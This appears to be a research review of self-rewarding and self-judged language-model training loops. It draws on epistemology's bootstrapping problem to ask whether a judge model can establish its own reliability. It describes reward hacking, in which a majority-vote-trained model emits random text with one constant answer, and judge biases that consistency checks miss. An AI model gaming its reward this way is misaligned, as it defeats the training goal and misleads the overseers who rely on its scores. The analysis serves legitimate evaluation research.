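Self-rewarding had nearly stopped improving by round 4, while meta-rewarding had not. It is less clear that a better judge caused the difference. When each final model chose the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the choice 64.5 percent of the time for meta-rewarding and 64.4 percent for self-rewarding. Meta-rewarding's lead was larger on 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled in advance, 57.4 to 53.0 percent, but that is a difference of only seven or eight pairs. Agreement with human rankings rose at first but did not keep rising.

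The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63 percent of the time at first and 98 percent after one round of training. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgment it read first. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and say that this bias hindered further improvement in the third. Adding a meta-judge therefore shifted the problem of unreliable judgment from the judge to the meta-judge. The win rates support B4 for four rounds of writing helpful replies, while the meta-judge's drift supports the critics' suspicion that a loop reinforces its judge's faults.

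### A guarantee of confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theorem that might show the process can continue safely, but its judge is much simpler than the one Yuan and colleagues used. An answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model, with no written verdict, as in the sharpening theory of Huang, Block and colleagues.

With no sampling error, a round of this training raises every answer's probability to the same power, greater than one, and rescales the results. Suppose that power is 2 and a model gives three answers probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. The first answer rises to 46 percent after one round and 58 percent after two, and eventually the model gives almost no other answer. The order of the answers never changes, so if the 35 percent answer is the right one, more rounds will not put it first.

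The guarantee rests on three main assumptions:

- The ideal model that each round aims at is one that training could actually produce.
- In every round and on every question, the model gives its most likely answer at least some minimum probability *c*.
- That answer always leads the runner-up by some minimum margin *γ*.

Let *n* be the number of answer pairs per round and *T* the number of rounds. Let *κ*₀ be the starting model's coverage coefficient (the average of 1 divided by the probability of its likeliest answer). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of questions on which the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − *δ* or less is at most

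1/(*γδ*√*n*) × [1/√*c* + √*κ*₀ / (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T*−1)/2)]

Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If *n* is 10,000 and *c* is 0.01, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues also prove that if the starting model's confidence is low enough, a single round can fail on a substantial share of questions, whatever the method. They conclude that repeating the loop overcomes the effect of a poor starting model.

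The theorem's second assumption undercuts this conclusion. The minimum probability *c* also applies to the starting model, so *κ*₀ is at most 1/*c*, and the second term is never larger than the first. Apart from the hidden constants, extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. Applying the minimum only to later rounds would make the theorem more informative, but it would also assume some of the stability that the theorem is meant to explain.

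More importantly, the theorem defines success as the model's confidence in its own favourite answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that replied "0" to every question with near certainty would meet this definition. The theorem therefore supports B3, in that training can build the result of a search for likely answers into the model, but it supports B4 only where those answers tend to be right.

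### When agreement becomes the goal

Something very close to that degenerate model has turned up in practice. Many researchers want rewards that need no answer key, because keys are hardest to obtain for the difficult problems that further progress requires. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a paper from March 2026, calls this a "fundamental scalability bottleneck". (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, usually against a key.)

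In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems, using the majority-vote reward of test-time reinforcement learning with 32 answers to each problem. They tested the model on competition problems from outside the training set. For comparison, they trained the same model with the correct answers.

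Early in training, majority voting and training on correct answers gave similar results. On two of the collections, both reached about the same peak accuracy, roughly double that of the starting model. The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. On these, accuracy with majority voting peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at about three quarters of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. Majority voting on the easier MATH problems led to the same collapse when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

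The reward jumped at the moment accuracy fell. When the researchers read the outputs, they found essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. If a model always gives the same answer, its answers always match, so it earns the maximum reward. This is *reward hacking*, in which training raises the measured reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

According to the shared-error objection, a loop will entrench mistakes the model already makes. In this case, training created a new mistake because the reward for agreement reinforced it. E4, the premise that training makes approved answers more probable, is almost enough to explain the damage.

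To prevent the collapse, Shafayat and colleagues tried stopping at the peak, which they could find by testing the model on 1 percent of the DAPO problems with known answers, but then the loop is no longer closed. They also tried training on only the easiest third of the problems. One version picked these by how strongly the model's votes agreed, so it needed no answer key. Accuracy kept improving through three passes over the easier problems and roughly matched the result of training on all of DAPO with correct answers. So the collapse was not inevitable within the period they tested, even without outside labels.

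The remaining remedy, which is the most informative about repetition, was to have the starting model vote once on every problem and to keep those answers as fixed labels. Training on these labels was stable and produced about the same accuracy as training on votes that the improving model kept updating. If a better generator also made a better judge, as B4 requires, the updated labels should have produced higher accuracy. One round of judging supplied nearly all the benefit in this experiment, which is good evidence for B1 to B3 but doesn't support B4.

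### R-Zero over fifteen rounds

Most of these experiments stop early, so they can't show what happens long after the peak. Wang and colleagues, who proved the bound on closed loops discussed earlier, ran a method called R-Zero for 15 rounds on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. R-Zero trains a Questioner, which invents problems, and a Solver, which answers each one several times and learns from the majority vote. If a share *p* of the Solver's answers agree with the majority, the Questioner earns

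1 − 2|*p* − ½|

minus a penalty for problems that resemble one another. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. This keeps the problems challenging, but it also steers training towards close votes, where the majority answer is a less reliable label.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on the same 500 problems at five points during the run, sampling eight solutions to each problem:

| Round | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
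|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 74.6 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

R-Zero's accuracy peaked at round 4. The paper dates the decline from round 9, though the model had already lost nearly five points by round 8. By round 15 it was less accurate on single attempts, solved fewer problems in eight attempts, and found about half as many different correct solutions. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, average accuracy rose while the range of problems the model could solve narrowed. R-Zero eventually declined on both measures, which is stronger support for E5.

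All six methods that Wang and colleagues tracked over 15 rounds improved, levelled off and then declined. They attribute this to a closed loop, in which a model trains on its own output and eventually has nothing new to learn from it. But their methods include SPIN, which trains on answers written by people, and AZR, which checks solutions by running code. Outside information evidently doesn't prevent the decline by itself, so the closed loop can't be the whole cause.

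They also offer a way to stop the loop in time without an answer key. After each round, they train a small separate model on the text the round produced and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text. A difference near zero means the new data mostly repeat the old. In the R-Zero run, the difference reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Stopping each of the six methods once the difference had stayed low for two rounds raised average accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3 percent, within a point of the result from picking the best version using an answer key.

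This result is useful to defenders of bootstrapping because it lets a loop keep its early gains without anyone marking its answers. But the signal measures novelty, so it would also stay high if the loop made new mistakes every round.

### Model collapse is a different failure

Critics often cite *model collapse*, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024, as evidence. In its basic form, each model trains on its predecessor's output with no selection among the samples, as in Zenil's resampling example. Random sampling alone doesn't favour any particular answer, so accuracy stays the same on average while variety shrinks. Larger samples slow the loss of variety.

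The judge determines which answers the training reinforces. In the example with convincing mistakes, accuracy stops at two thirds even with unlimited samples, because the judge treats those mistakes as right answers. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, more data seemed to make things worse. The model collapsed when it trained on a long stream of new problems but kept its accuracy when it trained on only the 30 problems of one competition. They suspect that with so few problems, the model soon settled on one answer to each, after which the reward no longer changed it.

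The remedies therefore differ. Song and colleagues cite research showing that a reliable verifier can prevent model collapse, but in a self-judged loop the verifier's reliability is in dispute. Shafayat and colleagues also call the failure they observed "model collapse", but they leave open how far the earlier findings apply to reinforcement learning, where the model doesn't simply imitate its output. Results on unselected data are therefore not evidence for E3, the claim that a judge approves the generator's mistakes.

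### Does training widen what a model can solve?

The fall in pass@k for large *k* is part of a wider dispute about reinforcement learning, including training that uses correct answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families and kinds of problem. They concluded that training makes some existing lines of reasoning more frequent and loses others, but adds no new ones, so the pretrained models could solve some problems that the trained versions could not.

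Training can't reinforce a correct answer the model never produces. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal version of this point by Davis and Recht (2025). It also notes a contrasting case from Yue and colleagues, in which learning from a stronger teacher did raise pass@k.

A language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so "never" in practice means that the answer won't appear in any feasible number of tries. Training on other problems can change that. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 20 percent of the time, independently. It can sometimes do each step already, but it gets all ten right only about once in ten million tries, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 80 percent,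 the model gets all ten right on 11 percent of tries.

Pass@k can also overstate the original model's ability. Answers to AIME competition problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. A model whose answers are more scattered is more likely to guess correctly in this way, so some of the ability that training appears to destroy may never have existed.

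Later experiments have found that training can widen a model's reach in some settings. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai (2026) studied agents, models that use tools over several steps, and varied both the number of attempts and the number of interactions allowed in each. On tasks that required combining several steps, the trained agent's lead over the original grew with the number of attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues had found the reverse in mathematics. Supervised training on the same data narrowed the agent's reach, so Zhai attributes the improvement to the agent's own exploration. This fits the ten-step example, in which training connects pieces the model could already produce separately.

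*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, adds teacher guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The survey concludes that training mostly concentrates a model's answers where it already succeeds but may produce new behaviour at the edge of its ability, which is consistent with all these results.

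None of this yet refutes I3 as a claim about reach, because the improved models had outside help. Zhai's agents received responses from their tools, and the curriculum had a teacher. In a closed loop, the model would have to identify a rare right answer by itself, and majority voting discards rare answers by design. Evidence against I3 would be a rise in pass@k at large *k* in a loop whose only judge is the model. The closest result here is R-Zero's rise in pass@8 from 73.8 to 75.4 percent between rounds 2 and 4, a gain of eight problems out of 500. That gain was gone by round 8.

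## Whether a judge can establish its own reliability

Wang and colleagues could see R-Zero decline because they tested it on 500 problems whose answers they knew. A developer without an answer key would have only the loop's own scores. According to the self-certification objection, those scores can't show that the judge works, because a source's own reports can't show that the source is reliable (premise C3). Philosophers have examined that premise closely, mostly using the example of a fuel gauge.

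### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel published the example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. One morning she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full". (She can see this.)
2. The tank is full. (She takes the reading at face value.)
3. So the gauge was right this time. (This follows from 1 and 2.)

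The next day the gauge reads "¼", so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and notes that the gauge was right again. After many such days her notes show no errors by the gauge, and she concludes that it is reliable, though she has never checked the tank with a dipstick. Most philosophers who have written about the case agree that her procedure gives her no reason to trust the gauge.

Vogel meant this as an objection to *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process formed it. The central idea, according to *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (Beddor, 2026), is that a belief is justified if and only if it tends to be true across some range of relevantly similar situations. Part of the theory's appeal is that people can know there is a tree outside without first proving that their eyes work. But the theory also seems to imply that each step of Roxanne's reasoning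 is justified. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing 1. Believing the gauge's readings is also a reliable process, because the gauge is reliable, so she is justified in believing 2. She reaches 3 by deduction, and induction from a long track record is usually a good way to reach true beliefs.

Bootstrapping is a problem even without induction. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne already knows her gauge is either always right or always wrong. One reading is then enough for her to deduce that it is always right. The deduction relies on *closure*, the principle that if someone's beliefs are justified, so is anything that follows from them.

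Many reliabilists add that a belief loses its justification if the believer has evidence against it. This condition doesn't solve the problem in Roxanne's case, because she has no evidence against her gauge. She only lacks evidence that it is reliable, and a theory that required such evidence in advance would no longer be reliabilism.

### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the difficulty extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. Such theories make some knowledge too easy to get. Suppose a table looks red, and you conclude that it is red. If it is red, it isn't a white table under red light. So you seem to have ruled out a white table under red light without checking the lamp, even though such a table would have looked the same.

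The obvious remedy is to require knowledge of a source's reliability first, but then it is hard to see how anyone could get started. As Van Cleve (2015) explains in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, we would need a reason to trust perception before we could learn anything from it, and only perception seems able to supply that reason. Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, concludes that we have only three options, all unattractive: accept easy knowledge, give up closure, or accept that we know nothing of this kind.

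In 2010 Cohen proposed a solution that requires no observation. Suppose that a card looks red. If looking red is a good reason to believe something is red, you may infer within the supposition that the card is red. You can then drop the supposition and conclude that if the card looks red, it is red. The same reasoning works for other cards and colours, so you have some reason to trust your colour vision before you open your eyes. Checking your vision against itself is then harmless, because it adds nothing to the reason you already had.

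Van Cleve replies that the experience of seeing red justifies the belief, and someone who merely supposes that a card looks red isn't having that experience. Even if Cohen is right about eyesight, his solution helps little with a fuel gauge or a trained model, because it starts from a rule of reasoning that anyone may use without evidence, and "whatever this network scores highly is good" is not plausibly such a rule.

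### Investigations that cannot lose

Titelbaum looks for the fault in what Roxanne could have known beforehand. However the tank and the gauge behaved, she was going to conclude that they matched. He calls an investigation of a claim *no-lose* if it meets three conditions:

- At the start, the investigator has no justification for the claim.
- She knows that at a particular later time she will still have no justification for denying it.
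- She knows that if the claim is true, she will by then have justification for believing it.

He argues that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, apart from a few special cases such as memory loss. In his example, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. If the rumour is true, the tales must be true, and if it is false, the jester must invent convincing ones. The jester talks all evening, and every tale happens to be true. It would be absurd for the king to conclude that the rumour is true, because he knew he would hear such tales in either case.

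Whether an investigation could fail should be judged by what the investigator knows in advance. Someone who drills directly above an oil field is bound to find oil, but she doesn't know the field is there, so for all she knows she could find nothing.

Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and offered a counterexample. Whatever method shows me that I am conscious could never show me that I am not, yet I know that I am conscious. Titelbaum answers that this case does not meet his first condition, because whenever I can plan an investigation, I already have justification for believing that I am conscious.

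A more serious objection to Titelbaum's principle is that some theories of justification can't easily satisfy it. He finds that a theory which allows some justified beliefs can avoid no-lose investigations by rejecting closure, by letting people trust certain sources without evidence that they are reliable, or by holding that people can always tell when they lack justification. Reliabilists who accept closure can hardly accept either of the other two, since they think a belief's justification may depend on facts the believer has no access to. Titelbaum also discusses a 2003 argument that any theory immune to bootstrapping leads to scepticism. Someone persuaded by it might accept Roxanne's reasoning to avoid scepticism. Titelbaum finds no-lose investigations harder to accept than that, but he doesn't claim to have found the only thing wrong with bootstrapping.

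### A score that is bound to rise

Training on a judge's verdicts is a lot like giving orders to the jester. The king asks for favourable stories, and the developer trains the generator to write answers that the judge will accept. In the simplest version of the loop, the judge's score cannot fall. Suppose a program keeps the answers the judge accepts, and training makes the model reproduce them in exactly those proportions. Let *m* be the average acceptance rate before training, and *v* the variance of that rate from one answer to another. Afterwards, the same judge's average acceptance rate is

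*m* + *v*/*m*

A variance is never negative, so the score goes up whenever the judge accepts some answers more readily than others. Nothing in the formula depends on which answers are right. Here are two judges at work on a generator that starts with 40 percent right answers:

| The judge accepts | Right answers, before → after | Judge's acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones | 40% → 64% | 50% → 62% |
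| 30% of right answers, 80% of wrong ones | 40% → 20% | 60% → 70% |

A developer who could see only the last column would be equally pleased with both judges, even though one has made the model considerably better and the other has halved its accuracy.

So a reliable judge can improve a model whether or not anyone knows it is reliable, just as a working gauge can keep Roxanne from running out of fuel. The defenders' premises B1 to B5 require only that the judge be reliable. But the rising score is not evidence of that reliability, because it would have risen even if the judge were unreliable.

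In real training, scores sometimes fall. Suppose they rise in 95 percent of runs with a good judge and in 80 percent of runs with a bad one. If a developer thought both kinds equally likely, then after seeing a rise she should be about 54 percent confident that her judge is good. This is no longer a no-lose investigation, because the score could have fallen, but it is still almost worthless as evidence. That suggests the important question is how much more likely the result would be with a good judge than with a bad one. A sudden rise can even be a bad sign. In the majority-vote experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the reward jumped at the moment accuracy collapsed.

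### Conclusions that return as evidence

Vogel asked how defenders of reliabilism can call Roxanne's procedure unreliable when every step in it is reliable. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, credits Jonathan Weisberg with a 2010 answer, the "No Feedback" rule. Under this rule, if certain evidence doesn't support a claim strongly enough by itself, people can't make up the difference by drawing further conclusions from that evidence and counting those as additional support.

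Roxanne has only a list of readings: full, a quarter, a half. A broken gauge could have produced the same list, so the list gives her no reason to think that hers works. Her belief that the tank was full on Monday comes from the list, so under Weisberg's rule it can't give her more reason to trust the gauge than the list does. Likewise, a developer who infers from the judge's marks that the answers are improving can't cite that improvement as a reason to trust the marks.

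Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, points out that this position can become awkward. He thinks Weisberg's rule most naturally blocks Roxanne's last step, so she may believe that her gauge has made no mistakes in ten days but not that it is reliable. But if the gauge has five possible readings, one that picked among them at random would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million tries. Anyone entitled to believe in the flawless record could hardly remain undecided about whether the gauge is reliable. Weisberg also allows for blocking an earlier step, but that means giving up closure.

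A different complaint is that the rule forbids too much. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, call Weisberg's general ban "unwarranted and unwelcome" and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to stop Roxanne. They draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science, in which Clark Glymour defended, in 1980, using a theory to help test itself. Suppose a theory holds that the pressure of a gas times its volume is always its temperature times an unknown constant *k*. A scientist takes one set of measurements and uses the theory to calculate that *k* is 2. If she does the same with a second set and gets 3, the result counts against the theory, even though she relied on it throughout. Roxanne's method differs because no sequence of readings could have counted against her gauge.

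### Whether bootstrapping is itself unreliable

Briesen defends reliabilism by evaluating Roxanne's method as a whole. The method certifies any gauge as reliable, whether the gauge works, is stuck or moves at random. It produces many false beliefs, so reliabilists can say that it is unreliable and that Roxanne's conclusion is unjustified.

This account applies to training loops. Suppose 100 developers each have a different judge, 60 of the judges are good, and every developer concludes that her judge is good once the scores it gives have risen. If the scores rise in every case, 60 developers are right. The same 60 would have been right if all 100 had declared their judges good without looking at any scores.

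The main objection is that a reliabilist can describe the same reasoning in many ways, each with a different degree of reliability. Roxanne's reasoning is unreliable if described as "certifying a source by its own reports", but looks much more reliable if described as "reading this particular gauge and reasoning carefully". Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Briesen replies that reliabilists have to solve it in any case. When someone recognises a maple tree through a window, for example, reliabilists need a principled reason to say she is using good eyesight and not "classifying trees from behind a solid obstruction". This is a fair reply to Vogel, but the defence still depends on a problem that has no agreed solution.

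His account also has a drawback. If circular reasoning is unreliable, reliabilists can still explain how ordinary beliefs about the world are justified, but they lose one way of showing that those beliefs are justified. Briesen thinks this loss is acceptable, since rival theories have trouble showing this too. But Weatherson (2009) argues in *A Reductio for Reliabilism* that a similar proposal by Hilary Kornblith makes the bootstrapping problem much harder for reliabilists and provides the materials for a quick refutation of one kind of reliabilism.

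### How much to trust an unchecked source

Barnett thinks Roxanne goes wrong much earlier, at step 2, when she believes the tank is full just because an unchecked gauge reads "full". In his view, it is wrong to rely on a questionable source about anything, so using one to assess itself is not a special kind of mistake.

He makes this precise with probabilities, a tool that Beddor also recommends to reliabilists who want to solve the bootstrapping problem. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions, and you think it equally likely that it is always right or that it guesses. Its *expected reliability* is the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely you think each one is:

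½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%

When the source answers "yes" to a question you had no opinion on, you should therefore be 75 percent confident that the answer is yes. If you keep to that figure, a thousand answers that you cannot check give you no more reason than before to think that the source is always right. Bootstrapping begins when you are more confident in the answers than the source's reliability justifies.

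A partly tested source can mislead people in the same way. Barnett adapts an example from Weisberg in which Charles knows that his barometer is either reliable (say, right 95 percent of the time) or perfect, and has no reason to favour either. He should be 97.5 percent confident in each reading, but he treats every one as certain. After a hundred days he has counted no errors, so he concludes that the barometer is perfect. A developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose she tests her judge against known answers and establishes that it is right at least 95 percent of the time. If she then counts all of its later verdicts as correct, she will seem to have excellent evidence that it is more accurate than that.

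The strongest objection to this view is that it may lead to scepticism. If we need a reason to trust a source before we can learn from it, we also need a reason to trust the source of that reason, and so on. Barnett suggests treating our own faculties differently from outside sources. We may be entitled to trust our memory and reasoning without first establishing that they are reliable, but not a gauge or a stranger. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, rejected this distinction, and many philosophers who reject scepticism have followed him.

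Developers don't have to settle that dispute. A judge is an external source of information for them, as the gauge is for Roxanne, so they can demand evidence that its scores are accurate without doubting their own perception.

### Tests that a judge can fail

C3 is too strong if it means that a source's reports are never evidence of its reliability. Barnett imagines an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. Carol meets an islander who is equally likely to be a knight or a fool and asks whether he is a knight. A knight always says yes, but a fool says yes only half the time. So if he says yes, she should raise her confidence that he is a knight from ½ to ⅔. He could have said no, which would have shown that he was a fool, whereas Roxanne's readings could not have counted against their source.

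His claim to be a knight is still weaker evidence than his word on other matters. If he says that a second islander, also equally likely to be a knight or a fool, is a knight, Carol should be ¾ confident that he is right. A fool can be wrong about someone else in either direction, calling a fool a knight or a knight a fool, but he can be wrong about himself only by calling himself a knight, so all errors in self-assessment are flattering.

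Consistency tests for a judge work similarly. A researcher asks which of two answers is better, then swaps their order and asks again. A judge that chose at random would pick the same answer both times half the time, while a perfect judge always would. If the judge is initially equally likely to be random or perfect, one pass raises the chance that it is perfect to ⅔, and ten passes on different pairs raise it to about 99.9 percent. The test requires no answer key, so even someone inside a closed loop can use it. It can detect a judge that mostly prefers whichever answer comes second, a fault that Ou and colleagues saw develop when they stopped swapping the order during training.

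However, a judge that is always wrong also picks the same answer both times. Barnett considers a source that is equally likely to be right 100, 50 or 0 percent of the time. If it claims to be perfectly reliable, the claim counts in favour of both extremes, and its expected reliability stays at one half. Passing ten consistency tests has the same effect. It nearly rules out guessing, but a perfect judge and one that is always wrong remain equally likely. This is a problem for Douven and Kelp if their restrictions require only that a test could have gone badly, because the consistency test meets that requirement.

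Although no one expects a language model to be wrong about everything, it might well be wrong about nearly every question of a certain kind, because of a misconception in its weights or a consistent bias toward long answers. How much a consistency test shows therefore depends on how likely such a bias was before the test. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 45 percent chance that her judge is perfect, a 50 percent chance that it is guessing, and a 5 percent chance that it is always wrong. After the judge passes ten consistency tests, she should be about 90 percent confident that it is perfect. This considerable gain relies on her initial estimate that such bias is rare, which no number of consistency tests can confirm.

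Self-preference is one bias that these tests can miss. Swapping the order of the answers can help expose an unsure judge, because such a judge often changes its verdict, but swapping can't expose a judge's firm preference for its own answers.

Suppose a developer measures progress by having the latest version of a model compare its answers with those of the previous version. It may rate its own answers higher because they are better, or because they agree with its current judgments. If training had introduced a new misconception, the model would probably rate the change as an improvement.

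### What makes a check independent

Everyone agrees that Roxanne should have used a dipstick to check her gas gauge, but Titelbaum complains that philosophers who ask for an "independent" check rarely explain what independence requires. He suggests that it may partly require that the investigator would notice a negative result. That seems necessary, but the case of the consistently biased judge shows that it isn't enough.

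Roxanne could compare her gauge with a second one. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, they may both be right or may share a fault. Melchior argues that if bootstrapping can't give us knowledge, then readings from two gauges can't by themselves show that both are accurate. Otherwise Roxanne could treat her gauge on Monday and her gauge on Tuesday as two sources and use each to confirm the other. The same problem arises when developers use an earlier version of a model to check a later one. The check may well reveal a mistake that has appeared since the earlier version, but not one that both versions inherited from pretraining.

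A model from a different company seems more promising, since it had different training and, as the study of medical images found, is less likely to accept the judge's mistakes. But different models also make many of the same mistakes. In the analysis of more than 350 models, larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so the models that look best qualified to check one another may be the most likely to miss the same mistakes.

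Correlated mistakes can make a cross-check much less reliable. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of a test right, and every question has four options. If their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, only about 2 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong. Now suppose half of each model's mistakes are on questions the other also gets wrong, and on those questions they choose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, as models did on one leaderboard in that analysis. About 8 percent of the answers they agree on are then wrong, and using their agreement as a training signal would reinforce these mistakes.

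An independent check can help test a judge's reliability even if it is less accurate than the judge. Suppose the check gives the right verdict on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, and its mistakes are independent of the judge's. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time would agree with it on 74 percent of the questions (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), while a judge that guessed would agree on 50 percent. A hundred comparisons would usually be enough to tell the two judges apart. But a judge that made the same mistakes as the check would agree with it every time and appear perfect.

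This calculation assumes that the developer knows how accurate the check is and that its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. If she learned both facts from a third model, she would have to ask the same questions about that model. To stop the regress, she needs something she has reason to trust independently of the models' reports, such as a calculation she can do herself or a record she can look up.

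## What enters from outside, and judgments about values

Developers who check a judge against a calculation or a record bring in information from outside the loop. Most published loops also take in outside information during training, although the information objection assumes in its first premise, I1, that none enters. Five kinds of input are common:

- Written principles tell the judge which quality to reward. They can be short because they only have to pick out an idea the model already has. Picking one idea out of a thousand takes about 10 bits.
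- Chosen prompts determine what the model practises and how difficult it is. Someone who collects competition problems has also already made sure that each one has a definite answer.
- Labelled development sets are small collections of questions with known answers. Developers use them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The labels may themselves come partly from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns self-improving agents, human experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39.
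- A stronger critic can pass on knowledge that the generator lacks.
- Program execution reveals what a piece of code does, which the model may have predicted wrongly. A single pass or fail provides at most one bit, but a training run can include millions of them.

I1 is therefore false of most real systems, and the information objection can't show that they will fail to improve. But this also weakens the defenders' evidence, because some of the improvement may come from outside inputs rather than the model's own judgment.

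### A critic stronger than the teacher

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a stronger critic contributes. It studies a common two-stage method in which a model first learns to imitate a teacher model's answers and then learns from a critic model's preferences. In ShareGPT, a popular training set, the teacher was GPT-3.5, while the critic was often the more capable GPT-4.

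They trained several open models on the same prompts. The two-stage method used 10 percent of the prompts for imitation and the rest for feedback, while the comparison method used all of them for imitation alone. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, adding GPT-4's feedback raised the win rate for nearly every model, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. But for every model, imitating GPT-4's answers alone worked at least as well. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the feedback added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues got similar results with Claude in both roles. This is surprising because the same model, with the same instructions, gave the feedback and evaluated the results, which should have favoured the models trained on feedback.

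They explain this with a simple simulation. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on pairs of the student's answers improves the student, but hardly any of those answers are as good as the teacher's, so training has few good answers to reinforce and the student improves more by copying the teacher.

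When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, it compared its own answers with the student's. But none of the models being trained judged its own answers, so these experiments don't rule out that a model can improve by training on its own verdicts, as the self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues did. Sharma and colleagues do show that an improvement credited to AI feedback may really come from a stronger model. They add that feedback could still work well if the answers are varied enough and the critic's preferences are good, and that it may be useful for other goals, such as safety.

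### How many human labels a judge can save

Measuring the result also requires outside information. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked how many expert labels a judge can replace when the model under test is at least as good as the judge.

Using the judge alone can be badly misleading. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge marks those extra right answers as wrong and the mistakes it shares as right, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, although B is the better model. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every model tested gets right all the questions the judge does, and more.

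A small number of expert labels can correct the bias. The judge marks a large number of answers, and experts mark a random sample that the judge has also marked. The developer then calculates

judge's average on the other answers + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on the sample

This estimate is correct on average, however biased the judge is, but it still varies from one sample to another. The judge is useful only if it reduces that variation, so that the developer needs fewer expert labels for the same precision. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the best unbiased method makes each expert label worth at most

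1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary ones. They also prove that if the judge marks between half and all of the answers correctly, but no larger a share than the model gets right, then ρ² is at most ½. Each label is then worth at most two, so the judge can save at most half of them.

This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. Suppose a model gets 90 answers in 100 right, and the judge grades 90 of them correctly. Even if it rejects all 10 wrong answers, it also rejects 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, and only an expert can tell which. In this example ρ² is 0.44, so each expert label is worth 1.8 ordinary ones.

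In practice, the savings were often smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge giving right-or-wrong verdicts never did better than the factor of two unless a leading model was judging a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label can be worth up to four. Choosing more carefully which answers the experts mark might also help somewhat.

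A copy of the model that judges by answering the same yes-or-no questions falls under the theorem, because it is exactly as accurate as the model. It may save no expert labels, since a copy that always gave the same answers as the model would approve all of them. Such a judge can still be useful in training, because the theorem limits only how much the judge helps in measuring the result. Measuring a frontier model equally precisely still takes at least half as many expert labels as it would without a judge.

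### Whether a short standard is enough for values

Experts can agree on how to mark a mathematics answer, but no calculation or program can determine whether a reply to a grieving customer is considerate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) points out that correct answers for a moral test are hard to construct because there are several moral frameworks and biases are widespread.

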